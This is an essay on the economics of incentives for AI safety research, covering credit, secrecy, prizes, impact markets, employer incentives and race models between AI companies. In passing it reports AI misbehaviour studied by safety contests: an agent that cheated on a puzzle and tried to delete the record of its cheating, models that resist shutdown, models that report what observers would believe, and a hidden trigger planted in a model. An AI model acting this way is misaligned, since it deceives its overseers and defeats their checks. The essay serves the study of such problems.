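The example assumes that all 12 researchers are equally good at both subjects, care only about credit, and know how much each field offers and how many people are in it. It also assumes that they lose nothing by changing fields. This last assumption matters a great deal, because the researcher who moved gained only 12.5. If she lost the equivalent of 15 by retraining, she would stay, and nobody would move despite the extra credit. Kitcher mentions retraining as an obstacle to changing fields, and calls it unreasonable to treat the number of researchers as fixed.

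Employers can also draw researchers away from safety work. If a company gave every capability researcher a bonus worth 50, the group would settle at 10 capability researchers and 2 safety researchers with the original credit, and at 9 and 3 with the higher credit. The higher credit would still move one person into safety work, but that would only cancel the effect of the bonus.

Safety research may also need several people before it produces much. Suppose all 12 start in capability research and get 75 each. Safety offers 450, but one person has only a 16 per cent chance of success, two have a 50 per cent chance, and four are certain to succeed. (These chances follow one of Kitcher's formulas, in which progress is slow until enough people join.) A researcher who moves alone can expect about 70, so she stays, even though two who move together can expect 112.5 each. Kitcher suggests that laboratory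 heads can solve this problem by taking their students with them. On this argument, persuading one professor to change subject could do more than offering slightly more credit to a hundred separate students.

In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) simulated 500 scientists who chose between an easy project and a hard one, but could see only what others within a set range were doing. At a range of about 24 units, everyone could see everyone else. At 12, most scientists chose the easy project, although the best division would have put more of them on the hard one. Below 7, nobody worked on the hard project. Researchers at AI companies often don't know what their competitors are working on, so they may crowd into the same problems even if credit would reward them for spreading out.

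The philosopher Michael Strevens developed Kitcher's idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He compared the priority rule with a scheme that rewards scientists for how much they add to their project's chance of success, and argued that the priority rule also comes close to the best division of labour. But this holds where a second success adds little to the first, as when a second team finds the structure of a molecule that is already known.

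Safety research often fails that condition. If one team reports that a monitor catches every attempt by an AI system to deceive it, a second team that tries to fool the monitor does valuable work, whether or not it succeeds. The priority rule gives that team little credit. Felipe Romero argues in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) that the rule systematically discourages scientists from repeating each other's work. So the theory supports giving more credit for safety research, but not giving all of it by the priority rule.

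Someone also has to raise the credit from 300 to 450, and no single body controls it. Rubin and Schneider argue that prestige builds up as individual scientists decide whom to associate with a discovery. James Sakoda published computer models of neighbourhood segregation one issue before Thomas Schelling did, in the same journal. Researchers still call this type of model the Schelling model, partly because Schelling later wrote an accessible book. A university can count safety papers towards promotion, and a conference can create an award for them, but neither can make people cite the work.

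### Sharing credit for a joint paper

Many safety projects need people from several organisations, for example when an outside group has a good test and a company has the model. The people involved then have to decide how to credit their joint work.

Suppose a paper by one author earns 1 unit of credit, and two people working together for the same length of time can write a better paper worth 1.5. If they split the credit, each gets 0.75, which is less than either would get alone. They will collaborate only if it saves them at least a quarter of their time. If both get the full 1.5, they will be keen to collaborate, but they can also add a friend who did nothing. The friend gains 1.5 and neither of them loses anything. Once this becomes common, an employer can't tell much from a name on a paper.

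A compromise might give each of two authors 1.1 and each of three authors 0.9. Two people would then gain by working together and lose by adding an idle third, but they would still welcome someone who made the paper at least 22 per cent more valuable. In practice nobody sets such numbers, and readers decide for themselves how much credit each author deserves. They often give disproportionate credit to scientists who are already eminent, a pattern that Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* describes. A graduate student who writes a paper with the head of a well-known laboratory may get less than her share even if she did most of the work.

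Coauthors also have an incentive to free-ride on each other's work. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied groups in which an outsider sees only the group's joint output. For example, two authors might each be able to spend another week checking their results. Each week of checking would add 10 to the credit for the paper, but the person who did it would give up the equivalent of 7. If they split the credit equally, the one who does the checking gets only 5 for it, so neither does any, although both would be 3 better off if both did.

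Holmstrom's solution is to bring in someone who can withhold the reward. If the authors share 20 when both have done their checking and get nothing otherwise, neither gains by leaving it to the other. A strict journal editor who rejects under-tested papers has roughly this effect. The authors can't easily enforce this themselves, because once they have a half-checked paper they will want whatever credit it can earn. Giving each author full credit would also work, since whoever did the checking would get all 10, but it would bring back the problem of the idle friend.

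Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, found that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when only the joint output is visible. With ten authors and an equal split, the person who did the week of checking would get 1 instead of 5.

### Credit that works across employers

Contributor statements deal with part of this problem. They list who did what, such as designing the study, writing the code or running the experiments, so a future employer can judge each person's work separately. They are especially useful when the authors have different employers, because a manager at one company has no other way of knowing what a collaborator at another did. However, authors write these statements themselves, and a junior author may not want to argue with a senior one about the wording.

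Giving credit for replications, datasets and negative results would encourage work that the priority rule neglects. In the earlier example, 450 units of credit are available to four safety researchers. If all of it goes to whoever gets a result first, none of them has a reason to check anyone else's findings. If a quarter of it is reserved for replications, one researcher can earn 112.5 units by doing them, as much as each of the other three gets for new results.

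Researchers could earn separate credit for disclosing a discovery and for validating it. *Priority of discovery in the life sciences* separates disclosure, when a scientist makes a finding public, from validation, when others assess whether it is accurate and important. The first team would get credit for disclosing that a safety method seems to work, and later teams would get credit for testing it.

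Negative results are harder to reward sensibly. ASU News' *How evolution can change science for the better* (2021) describes how a preference for positive results makes some effects seem real because the evidence against them is unpublished. In safety research, five companies could each try the same method of detecting deception because none reported that it failed. But anyone can get a negative result by running a bad experiment. Journals can reduce this risk by reviewing the plan before the experiment begins and promising to publish whatever the result.

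In *Toward a new economics of science* (1994), Dasgupta and David warned that the reward system is in a delicate balance and that even minor changes might do unexpected damage. Evidence from universities that have changed what they reward comes later, as does evidence from open-source programmers, who can use public contributions to show employers their skills.

### Two collaborations in 2025

AI companies have already shared credit for safety work at least twice. In July 2025, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper on checking the written reasoning that some AI models produce before they answer. Its 41 authors, including Mark Chen of OpenAI and Yoshua Bengio, came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, universities, nonprofits and the UK's AI Security Institute.

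The order of the names was carefully diplomatic. The two equal first authors, Korbak and Balesni, worked for the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, so no AI company had the most prominent position. The three equal senior authors, listed last, came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The other 36 names were in alphabetical order, which shows a future employer almost nothing about what each of them did. Several well-known people, including Geoffrey Hinton, appeared separately as endorsers. Their reputations helped the paper, and keeping them off the author list probably left more credit for the people who wrote it.

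The paper shows that competitors can agree to share a byline, but this was an easy case because it set out a position and a research agenda. No company had to reveal an unpublished method or let outsiders use an unreleased model. Most of its authors already worked on safety or ran large research organisations. The paper may have encouraged others to take up the subject, but its byline is not evidence that credit brought anyone into the field.

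The second collaboration involved only OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2025 each company ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. They published separate reports on the same day in August. Anthropic's report listed its own researchers as authors, with Samuel Bowman first.

Publishing separately avoided most of the problems of joint authorship, because neither company had to agree to the other's conclusions and nobody had to work out how to divide the credit. They published on the same day, so neither could beat the other to it. The staff also got public recognition for finding faults in models already in use, work that is close to the kind of checking the priority rule discourages. But the arrangement depended on both companies' permission, so a researcher at either one who wanted the credit could not have decided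 on her own to test the other's models in this way.

### When a company keeps the work secret

A lot of useful research never leaves the company that paid for it. Outsiders can't cite work they can't see, so a researcher who spends three years on it may appear to have done nothing. Gans, Murray and Stern (2013), in *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, analyse this as a conflict between companies and the scientists they employ. Many scientists want to publish, but publishing can help their employer's competitors.

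Supporters of credit can reply that secrecy is often temporary. Bell Laboratories kept the transistor secret for about seven months after its researchers made the first one in December 1947, according to Barba Navaretti and colleagues. The company wanted to understand the device better and file for patents, while the inventors, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, wanted to publish. They eventually published, and shared a Nobel Prize with William Shockley in 1956.

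They were also lucky that nobody else got there first. Barba Navaretti and colleagues cite an estimate that about 25 organisations could have made a transistor if they had known that it was possible. Under the priority rule, a researcher who waits can lose all of her credit. If there is a 5 per cent chance each month that someone else will publish the same result, she has a 26 per cent chance of losing priority during a six-month embargo like the one at Google DeepMind. The company could reduce that risk by lodging a sealed and dated description with an independent body, which would open it when the embargo ended. The French Academy of Sciences has long accepted sealed notes for this purpose. This protects the researcher's claim, but nobody else can use her result until the description is opened.

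Companies also have their own reason to publish safety research. David observes that scientists trust results less when they can't see the methods. Safety is also harder to demonstrate than capability, so customers and governments have more reason to ask how a company knows its model is safe. A company that wants people to believe its safety claims may have to let its researchers explain them, and the researchers then get the credit.

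That argument applies best to research with reassuring results. A company has much less reason to publish a study that finds a serious fault in its product, or a method that gives it an advantage over competitors. Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, thought that conflicts between open science and commercial research were unavoidable, and saw them as a reason for continued public funding. Universities and government institutes can give researchers somewhere to publish, but they can't release what a company has decided to keep secret. Only colleagues and managers at the company can give credit for that work, and they have every reason to reward whatever the company most wants done.

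## The case for paying for results

A grant committee has to judge research before it is done. Applicants know better than the committee how good their ideas are, but they all have reason to sound confident. Supporters of paying for results would rather announce a reward, let anyone try, and pay whoever succeeds.

Oscar Delaney (2026), in *AI safety prizes*, calls grants "push funding" and payment for finished work "pull funding". Delaney thinks pull funding suits problems where nobody can predict the winner but a good answer is easy to check. A donor can also keep the money invested until there is finished work to pay for, which Delaney thinks could more than double it. By then, AI systems may be able to help judge the work.

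### Who takes the risk

Funders can pay for results in several ways. A prize goes to whoever meets a target or produces the best entry. With a purchase commitment, a funder promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, on agreed terms, if it meets a specification. Retrospective funding pays for finished work that the funder may never have asked for.

| | Who loses money if the research fails | Who pays while the work goes on | What the funder has to judge |
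|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Funder | Funder | How promising the people and the plan are |
| Prize | Entrants | Entrants | Whether an entry meets the target, or which entry is best |
| Purchase commitment | Producers | Producers | Whether the product meets the specification |
| Retrospective funding | Researchers or their backers | Researchers or their backers | How much good the finished work has done |

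Only the grant pays a researcher's rent while she works.

In *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983), the economist Brian Wright treated the choice between patents, prizes and research contracts as depending on who knows an invention's cost and value. A sponsor needs a good estimate of the cost to write a contract, and of the value to set a prize. A patent requires neither, because customers decide what the invention is worth, but they then pay a monopoly price for it. Supporters of safety prizes therefore have to show that funders can judge the value of a safety result more reliably than they can pick the person who will produce it.

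### Buying patents and vaccines

In 1839 the French government bought the patent on the daguerreotype, an early kind of photograph, and let everyone use it. Kremer, in *Patent Buyouts* (1998), proposed doing this regularly, with an auction to find the price.

Suppose the highest bid for a patent is $10 million. The public value is probably higher, because a company can't capture all the benefit its customers get. The government therefore multiplies the bid by a typical ratio of public to private value, which Kremer suggests might be two. It pays the inventor $20 million and makes the invention free to use. A few patents, chosen at random, are sold to the highest bidder instead, which gives bidders a reason to bid honestly. An inventor could still bribe someone to bid $15 million, and would collect an extra $10 million if the government then bought the patent.

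Paying twice what companies bid for a result would not help much with safety research. Few companies would bid for the exclusive right to a finding that a monitoring method fails, however useful the finding is to everyone else, so the payment would usually be zero.

Purchase commitments also address the risk that a funder may break its promise. Once a manufacturer has paid to develop a vaccine, buyers can push the price down to the cost of making one more dose. A company that expects this may never start development. In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to subsidise pneumococcal vaccines for low-income countries. Manufacturers that wanted a share signed contracts to supply doses for no more than $3.50 each.

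Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) report in *Advance Market Commitments* that the programme has helped to immunise more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. They accept that nobody knows what would have happened without it. Coverage in the countries concerned caught up with the global rate about five years faster than it did for rotavirus vaccine, which had similar support but no purchase commitment. But the first vaccines were already in late development, so this is better evidence that purchase commitments get factories built than that they lead to discoveries.

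For AI safety, Delaney suggests a commitment to buy devices that would let a data centre run existing models but not train new ones. A buyer could specify such a device in detail and count how many arrived, which isn't possible for most safety research.

### Ten entrants for one prize

Suppose a funder offers $1 million for the best test for reward hacking, and an entry costs $100,000 to prepare. The entrants have equal chances and care only about their average gain. With five entrants, each has a one-in-five chance of winning, which is worth $200,000. Subtracting the cost of entry leaves an average gain of $100,000, so more people enter. With ten entrants the average gain is zero, and an eleventh would expect to lose about $9,000, so nobody else joins.

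The ten have spent $1 million between them to win $1 million. If any one of them could have produced an equally good test, $900,000 of the spending went to duplicated work.

But often nobody knows who will succeed, so some duplication is useful. Suppose each entrant has an independent 20 per cent chance of finding a test that works, and the funder keeps the money if they all fail. Entry now stops at eight, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 83 per cent. If a working test is worth $1 million to the world, four entrants would be best, because a fifth adds only 8 percentage points to the chance of success, worth about $82,000, and costs $100,000. If the test is worth $5 million, the best number is eleven, and the prize is too small to attract that many.

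Competition also gives people a reason to hide what they have learned. Delaney proposes smaller prizes along the way for partial results and informative failures, on condition that the winners share what they found.

A harder problem is that nine of the ten entrants in the first contest lose $100,000. A company can treat that loss as a business expense, but a doctoral student can't, even if she has the best idea. The funder could give promising entrants a small grant first. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay that argues for much larger rewards, predicts that investors will pay contestants' costs in return for a share of the winnings. Either way, somebody has to judge in advance who will succeed, which the prize was supposed to make unnecessary.

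Real entrants sometimes spend far more than this model predicts. Twenty-six teams together spent over $100 million trying to win the Ansari XPRIZE, which offered $10 million for a private spacecraft. Presumably they also wanted publicity and future customers. A safety prize can offer publicity, but safety results are less likely to lead to something a company can sell.

### How an impact certificate works

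Impact certificates are an attempt to get investors to carry the risk of retrospective funding. Here is a simple case:

1. A researcher needs $50,000 to build a test for reward hacking. She issues a certificate that entitles its owners to any later payment for the project's results, and divides it into 100 shares.
2. An investor who thinks she will succeed buys 60 shares for $50,000. She keeps the other 40.
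3. She builds the test and publishes it. Anyone can use it, because the certificate covers only the right to payment.
4. If early signs are good, the investor can sell the shares to someone else at a profit.
5. A year later, a foundation decides that the test is worth $150,000 and buys the whole certificate. Whoever holds the 60 shares gets $90,000 and the researcher gets $60,000. The foundation then retires the certificate, so that nobody can sell it again.

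If the test had been useless, the investor would have lost $50,000 and the researcher would still have had the money to do the work.

The final price has to cover failed projects as well as successful ones. To break even, an investor who gives the project a 20 per cent chance of success needs to expect about $417,000 for the whole certificate if it works. If a foundation pays successful projects only what they cost, investors will soon stop funding new ones.

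A certificate's price also can't fall below zero, so investors can profit from projects that do harm on average. A project with equal chances of doing $1 million of good and $3 million of harm does $1 million of harm on average, but its certificate is worth up to $500,000 to an investor, who doesn't have to pay for the harm. The final buyer can reduce this problem by promising to consider a project's risks as well as its outcome.

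Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, began as an attempt to make such markets work. It launched its first site in under two weeks, for a small round of forecasting projects, and then had little to do for six months while the projects ran. In a later round it offered shares in more than 50 proposals, some on AI alignment. Five grant programmes agreed to act as final buyers, and successful investors won money they could give to charity.

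Manifund's *What happened to impact markets* concludes that the small trials did not succeed. Few people can judge an early project, and the arrangement is more trouble than it is worth for small sums. When Manifund's representative offered a conference session on the subject, nobody signed up. The paper still calls impact markets the best known way to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale, but says an ordinary company can provide many of the benefits, with investors buying shares in it and a foundation paying it a prize if the work turns out well.

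### Quadratic funding

Somebody still has to decide what a finished project is worth. Quadratic funding bases the decision on how many people give money to a project and how much each of them gives. A matching fund tops up their gifts so that

total = (√gift 1 + √gift 2 + … + √gift n)²

If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots of their gifts add up to 100. The project gets the square of that sum, $10,000, of which the matching fund pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10, so the project gets $100 and the matching fund pays nothing.

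The formula addresses free riding. With 100 gifts of $1, an extra cent from one donor raises the project's total by about a dollar. If all 100 donors benefit equally, each gets only a hundredth of the benefit, and the hundredfold increase makes up for that.

A person with $100 can raise a project's match from $0 to $9,900 by opening 100 accounts and giving $1 from each. This also hurts honest projects, because matching funds are limited. Suppose the fund has $5,000 and an honest project has 50 real donors who give $1 each, enough for a match of $2,450. If the organisers shrink every match in proportion to fit the fund, the project with fake donors gets about $4,000 and the honest one gets about $1,000.

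Identity checks can stop fake accounts but not collusion, since one person can give 100 real friends $1 each to donate. Organisers can reduce the match for people who repeatedly support the same projects, but colleagues who simply agree with each other would lose out too. AI safety is a small field in which many donors know one another, so collusion would be hard to tell apart from agreement.

### What AI safety contests have produced

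In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit then about a year old, ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI model to report what it knows. In one example, an AI system guards a diamond with a camera, and a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The system may know the diamond is gone, but training might have taught it to say what a person watching the video would believe.

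Entrants to the Alignment Research Center's ELK contest had to propose a training method that survived every counterexample the centre had listed, according to its *Prizes for ELK proposals*. The centre also paid $11,000 to four people for ideas they had suggested before the contest. It was pleased with the quality of the entries, but its *ELK prize results* says that most explored approaches it had already considered, and that it had underestimated how much they would overlap. The theory predicts this duplicated effort. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000. But Holden Karnofsky's *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* says the contest was mostly meant to find people the centre might hire, and overlap matters less for that purpose.

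AI Alignment Awards asked for ideas on two problems, AI systems that learn the wrong goal and AI systems that resist being switched off. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered up to $100,000 for an exceptional entry, but the largest prize awarded was $16,000. In *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, the judge John Wentworth calls one $11,000 winner's proposal not particularly promising, though it showed an unusually strong grasp of the problem. Rewarding that grasp is reasonable, but it is close to how a grantmaker chooses people to fund.

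The Inverse Scaling Prize had a more measurable target: tasks that language models do worse on as they get bigger. One winning task told a model to finish a famous quotation with a different ending, and larger models were more likely to give the familiar one. The organisers awarded no first or second prizes because no entry met the criteria (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, *Inverse Scaling*, 2023). *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) retested the winning tasks on models trained with about five times as much computing power, and on several of them performance improved again at the largest sizes. A funder that waits longer before paying will reward fewer results that don't hold up, but the researcher has to wait longer to be paid.

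SafeBench, a contest for new safety tests, has the best evidence of practical use. The US and UK government AI institutes and Anthropic have all used Cybench, a winning test of hacking ability, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. But the prize may not have caused the work. The developers of AgentDojo, another winner, released it and presented it at a major conference before the award, according to Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins $50,000 prize in the SafeBench competition*.

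Palisade Research's 2025 contest drew the most entries of these five for the least money. The contest, described in *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025), asked for examples of AI agents misbehaving. In the winning entry, an agent that had to solve a puzzle by hand wrote a program to do it, then tried to delete the file that recorded its cheating.

| Contest | Money offered | Entries | Awards |
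|---|---|---|---|
| ELK, 2022 | $5,000 to $50,000 per prize | 197 | 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, $274,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022–23 | $250,000 | 99 | 11 prizes, $55,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–23 | Up to $100,000 per prize | 118 | 7 prizes, $61,000, plus honourable mentions of $1,000 |
| SafeBench, 2024–25 | $250,000 | Nearly 100 | 8 prizes, $250,000 |
| Misalignment Bounty, 2025 | $250 to $1,000 per prize | 295 | 9 prizes, $3,750 |

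Together these contests paid out about $650,000, less than the combined annual pay of two alignment researchers at the bottom of Anthropic's advertised range. SafeBench paid the most per entry, about $2,500 on average, which would hardly cover the cost of building a serious test. Most entrants must have had other reasons to take part or already been doing the work.

Austin Chen, who also works on Manifund, commented on Delaney's post that people overrate the size of the prize pot. Chen thinks a well-known blog's book review contest is very good at finding talented writers, while some large Open Philanthropy prizes were disappointing. An earlier AI Alignment Prize fits this view. Its entries fell from 40 in the first round to 10 in the fourth, and *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* lists lack of prestige among the reasons it had trouble attracting people.

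Contest organisers reported who won but not what entrants did next, so there is little evidence on whether contests keep people in the field. Thane Ruthenis was recognised in the ELK contest and won an AI Alignment Award the following year. Tomek Korbak, a first author of the 2025 paper on monitoring AI models' written reasoning, had earlier helped to write a winning entry for the Inverse Scaling Prize. But Korbak was already studying how to train language models to behave better, so little of that career can be credited to the prize.

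### Can anyone score safety research?

Critics doubt that prizes suit a field whose results are hard to measure. Suppose a funder offers a prize for a monitor that catches 95 per cent of the attacks on a published list. An entrant can tune a monitor to the list and win even if it misses every attack that isn't on it. A reader commenting on *Pulling on AI safety with money* adds that where a reliable score exists, AI systems may already be able to do the research by trial and error, so there is less need to pay people for it.

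The essay replies that prizes are meant for problems where the goal is clear but the route is not, such as proving mathematically that a model has some desirable property. A computer can check the proof, although someone still has to choose a property worth proving. Delaney thinks prizes would suit hardware for checking how people use AI chips, and perhaps some work on monitoring untrustworthy models. Delaney doubts that anyone can write a precise target for solving alignment, and would exclude policy research altogether.

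Organisers can make cheating harder by keeping part of the test secret. The Inverse Scaling Prize checked entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting the quirks of one public model. People also checked samples of the answers in each winning task. Without these checks, an entrant could have swapped "true" and "false" in a list of easy questions so that better models scored worse. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a $50,000 contest that also relied on secrecy, because entrants had to find a trigger that the organisers had hidden in a model.

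A secret test still covers only the attacks its designers thought of. A funder could hold back half the prize for six months and give it to anyone who defeats the winning method. That would also pay for checking that the priority rule does little to reward.

Expert judges can refuse to reward an entry that follows the rules without serving their purpose, but entrants then have to trust the judges. *Pulling on AI safety with money* describes an XPRIZE contest in which the organisers changed the rules partway through and many teams dropped out. Several of the remaining teams met the published criteria, but the judges awarded no grand prize, and the contestants were furious. The essay recommends spending a few million dollars on choosing and defining targets before committing billions to them.

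Even a well-designed prize may mean little to people who already have well-paid jobs. The smallest ELK prize, $5,000, is about three or four days' pay at the salaries Anthropic advertises. Delaney suggests limiting some prizes to researchers outside the frontier companies, who are more likely to want the money.

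## The case that employers' priorities decide the outcome

Sceptics think grants, credit and prizes are aimed at the wrong people because they reward researchers, while managers decide how much safety research a company does. In their view, managers support as much as they think the company can do while staying competitive. Outside rewards may therefore change who does the research, but would have little effect on how much gets done.

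### What the employer controls

Suppose a foundation offers $50,000 for a better test for reward hacking, and an engineer at a frontier company thinks she could build one. Her manager has assigned her to make training cheaper. If he lets her spend a day a week on the test, she has a fifth less time for the work that will count towards promotion. She also needs computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic describes its own as "a single, fungible pool" shared among research, model development, customers and internal use. Any chips she gets are ones another team wanted. The test would be most useful on an unreleased model, and the company decides who can experiment on those. If the company won't let her publish, she may be unable to collect the money.

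Decisions about assignments, promotion, computing power, access to models and permission to publish can each stop the project, and the foundation controls none of them. Even if she gets to do the project, the company might replace her by moving a colleague from safety to training, which would leave the number of safety researchers unchanged. This argument applies mainly to companies, since professors have far more freedom.

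### The multitask model

The company's own rewards matter too. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard theory of how an employer should reward people who do several tasks when it can measure some of them imperfectly and others not at all. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a commission on what it can measure, and has to weigh the extra work the commission brings against the unmeasured work it displaces.

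Suppose a company can measure capability work but not safety work. If we ignore luck for the moment, the model gives this rule:

best commission on capability = value of capability work − (value of safety work × safety work displaced)

Suppose an hour of capability work is worth 10 to the company and displaces half an hour of safety work. If the company values an hour of safety work at 2, the best commission for an hour of capability work is 9. If it values safety work at 8, the best commission is 6, and at 20 it is zero. Luck lowers the best commission further, because most people dislike pay that depends on luck.

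So measurement problems don't force a company to neglect safety. A company that cared enough about it would pay a flat salary and tell people what to work on. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so a worker on a flat salary will still do that much work and won't mind which tasks it involves. Large rewards for capability results therefore reflect, at least in part, what the company wants.

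A flat salary has a drawback for the employer, though, because a small outside bonus is enough to redirect a researcher who doesn't mind which task she does. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that employers should restrict outside activities most tightly where performance is hard to measure and reward. An employer can let salespeople on commission do personal business during office hours, because time away from selling reduces their pay, but needs a rule against it for bureaucrats on a fixed wage. By the same reasoning, an AI company has a motive to ban outside bonuses even if it does not object to safety research.

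### A bonus from outside

Suppose a researcher has 40 hours a week, and her employer's rewards make an hour of capability work worth 3 to her and an hour of safety work worth 1. She spends all 40 hours on capability. If a foundation adds a bonus of 1 per hour of safety work, an hour of safety is worth 2 to her, still less than 3, so she keeps doing only capability work. At a bonus of 2, she is indifferent between the two kinds of work. Above 2, she moves all her time to safety.

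Real people respond less abruptly, partly because many of them like the work. Suppose she also enjoys safety research, and the enjoyment is worth 4 for the first hour of the week and falls steadily to nothing by the twentieth. She will then do 10 hours without any bonus, because the tenth hour is worth 2 in enjoyment and the employer's reward adds 1.

| Outside bonus for an hour of safety work | Hours of safety work if she cares only about rewards | Hours if she also enjoys it |
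|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 15 |
| 2 | Anything from 0 to 40 | At least 20 |
| 2.5 | 40 | 40 |

A bonus of 1 had no effect before, but now it adds five hours a week. Outside rewards should therefore work best on people who already partly want to do safety research, and AI companies may have quite a few of them.

But the employer can respond by ending its own reward for safety work. If it does, the researcher who enjoys safety work goes back to 10 hours despite the bonus of 1. The foundation is then paying for hours she used to do without it, and the company has saved money. With a bonus of 2.5, the researcher who cares only about rewards would go back to doing no safety work, because 2.5 is less than 3. The employer could also raise the reward for capability work, which costs more, or forbid her to take the bonus, which costs almost nothing.

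Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer that wants both kinds of work would do better to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and those that are hard to measure to another, so that strong rewards for the first kind don't draw effort away from the second. A separate safety team does roughly this. The company still decides the team's size, though sceptics think competition largely determines it.

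### Why companies might race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. In the model, being first is enormously valuable, and a catastrophe hurts every company, whoever causes it. Dividing the same total resources among more companies therefore shifts them towards speed and raises the risk.

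When there are enough companies, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. An example with invented numbers shows how. Two companies can each race or stay out. Each would lose 100 in a catastrophe, which has a 40 per cent chance of happening if both race and 30 per cent if only one does. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 60, and two racing companies are equally likely to win. When both race, each can expect to lose 22. If one dropped out while the other carried on, it could expect to lose 30, so it stays in. If neither raced, both would get zero, but either could then expect to gain 12 by starting alone.

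The model also implies that giving each company more resources, such as money, always brings AGI sooner. This may also make AGI safer when there are few companies, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are more than a certain number.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantitatively models a similar race between three companies. They start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. Safety gets 5 per cent and customers get the rest. Finishing earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a year's lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three have at stake.

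A company that speeds up gets all of the advantage but bears only a third of the extra danger. It will accept another month's delay only if this reduces the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's values this is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 points. (A risk of 1 per cent a month for a year adds up to 12 points.) If the three companies decided together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25 points.

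Gan then makes every company spend more of its computing power on safety.

| Safety share imposed on every company | Capability share when they race | Risk of catastrophe when they race | Risk under a coordinated pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

A fivefold increase in safety computing cuts the risk by less than a third, because the companies use part of the added safety to go faster. Coordinating their pace reduces it far more, even with no extra computing for safety.

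### How far to trust the numbers

These figures are scenario inputs and their consequences, not estimates. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, then chooses the strength of competition that produces this split, so the model can't show that competition drives real companies. If the starting risk is 25 per cent instead, coordination cuts it to 3.8 per cent. If the starting risk is below about 12 per cent, no strength of competition reproduces the assumed race. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 per cent, but the surveys didn't ask about development at full speed, where the risk is presumably higher.

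Two other features of the model probably exaggerate the contrast in the last row of the table. When safety takes 25 per cent of computing power and capability takes 75, none is left for customers. The model ignores revenue from customers, but a real company would soon run out of money without it, so it would have less room to speed up. The coordinated pace is also very slow. With safety at 5 per cent, companies put 0.06 per cent of their computing power into capability research, and the period lasts 69 months instead of 18. If they could agree to a delay of at most 12 months, the risk would be 47 per cent, fairly close to the 53.6 per cent that the larger safety share achieves without any agreement on speed.

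The models also differ on whether one cautious company can make a difference. Harris School of Public Policy (2026), which employs two of the AGI model's three authors, reports that rivals should slow down if one company makes a believable commitment to caution, and that this can leave them all better off. In Gan's main case, the rivals slow down only partly. If one company adopts the coordinated pace, the other two cut their capability share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. This reduction in risk is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve.

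Competition doesn't always make companies hurry, either. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can make companies release AI too early, but they may also wait to learn from a rival's experiments at no cost. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. When the companies are level, both pause if their technology is only a little ahead of what is safe, and race if it is far ahead. This result suggests that it matters how far safety has fallen behind, though faster progress on safety doesn't rule out a race in this model.

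### Rules that bind every company

If competition is the problem, the obvious remedy is to bind all the competitors at once. One proposal, from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, is that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. In 2023 OpenAI voluntarily pledged to devote, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI.

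Gan asks whether the computing power for a rule of this kind should come from customers or from capability research, and measures each option by the services customers would lose. Taking it from customers hurts them now, while taking it from capability research delays both better models and the day when the research chips become free to serve customers. In the main scenario, customers lose less if the computing power comes from their share, provided they would get more than 63.5 per cent of the total once the research was finished. Below that, capability research should contribute too.

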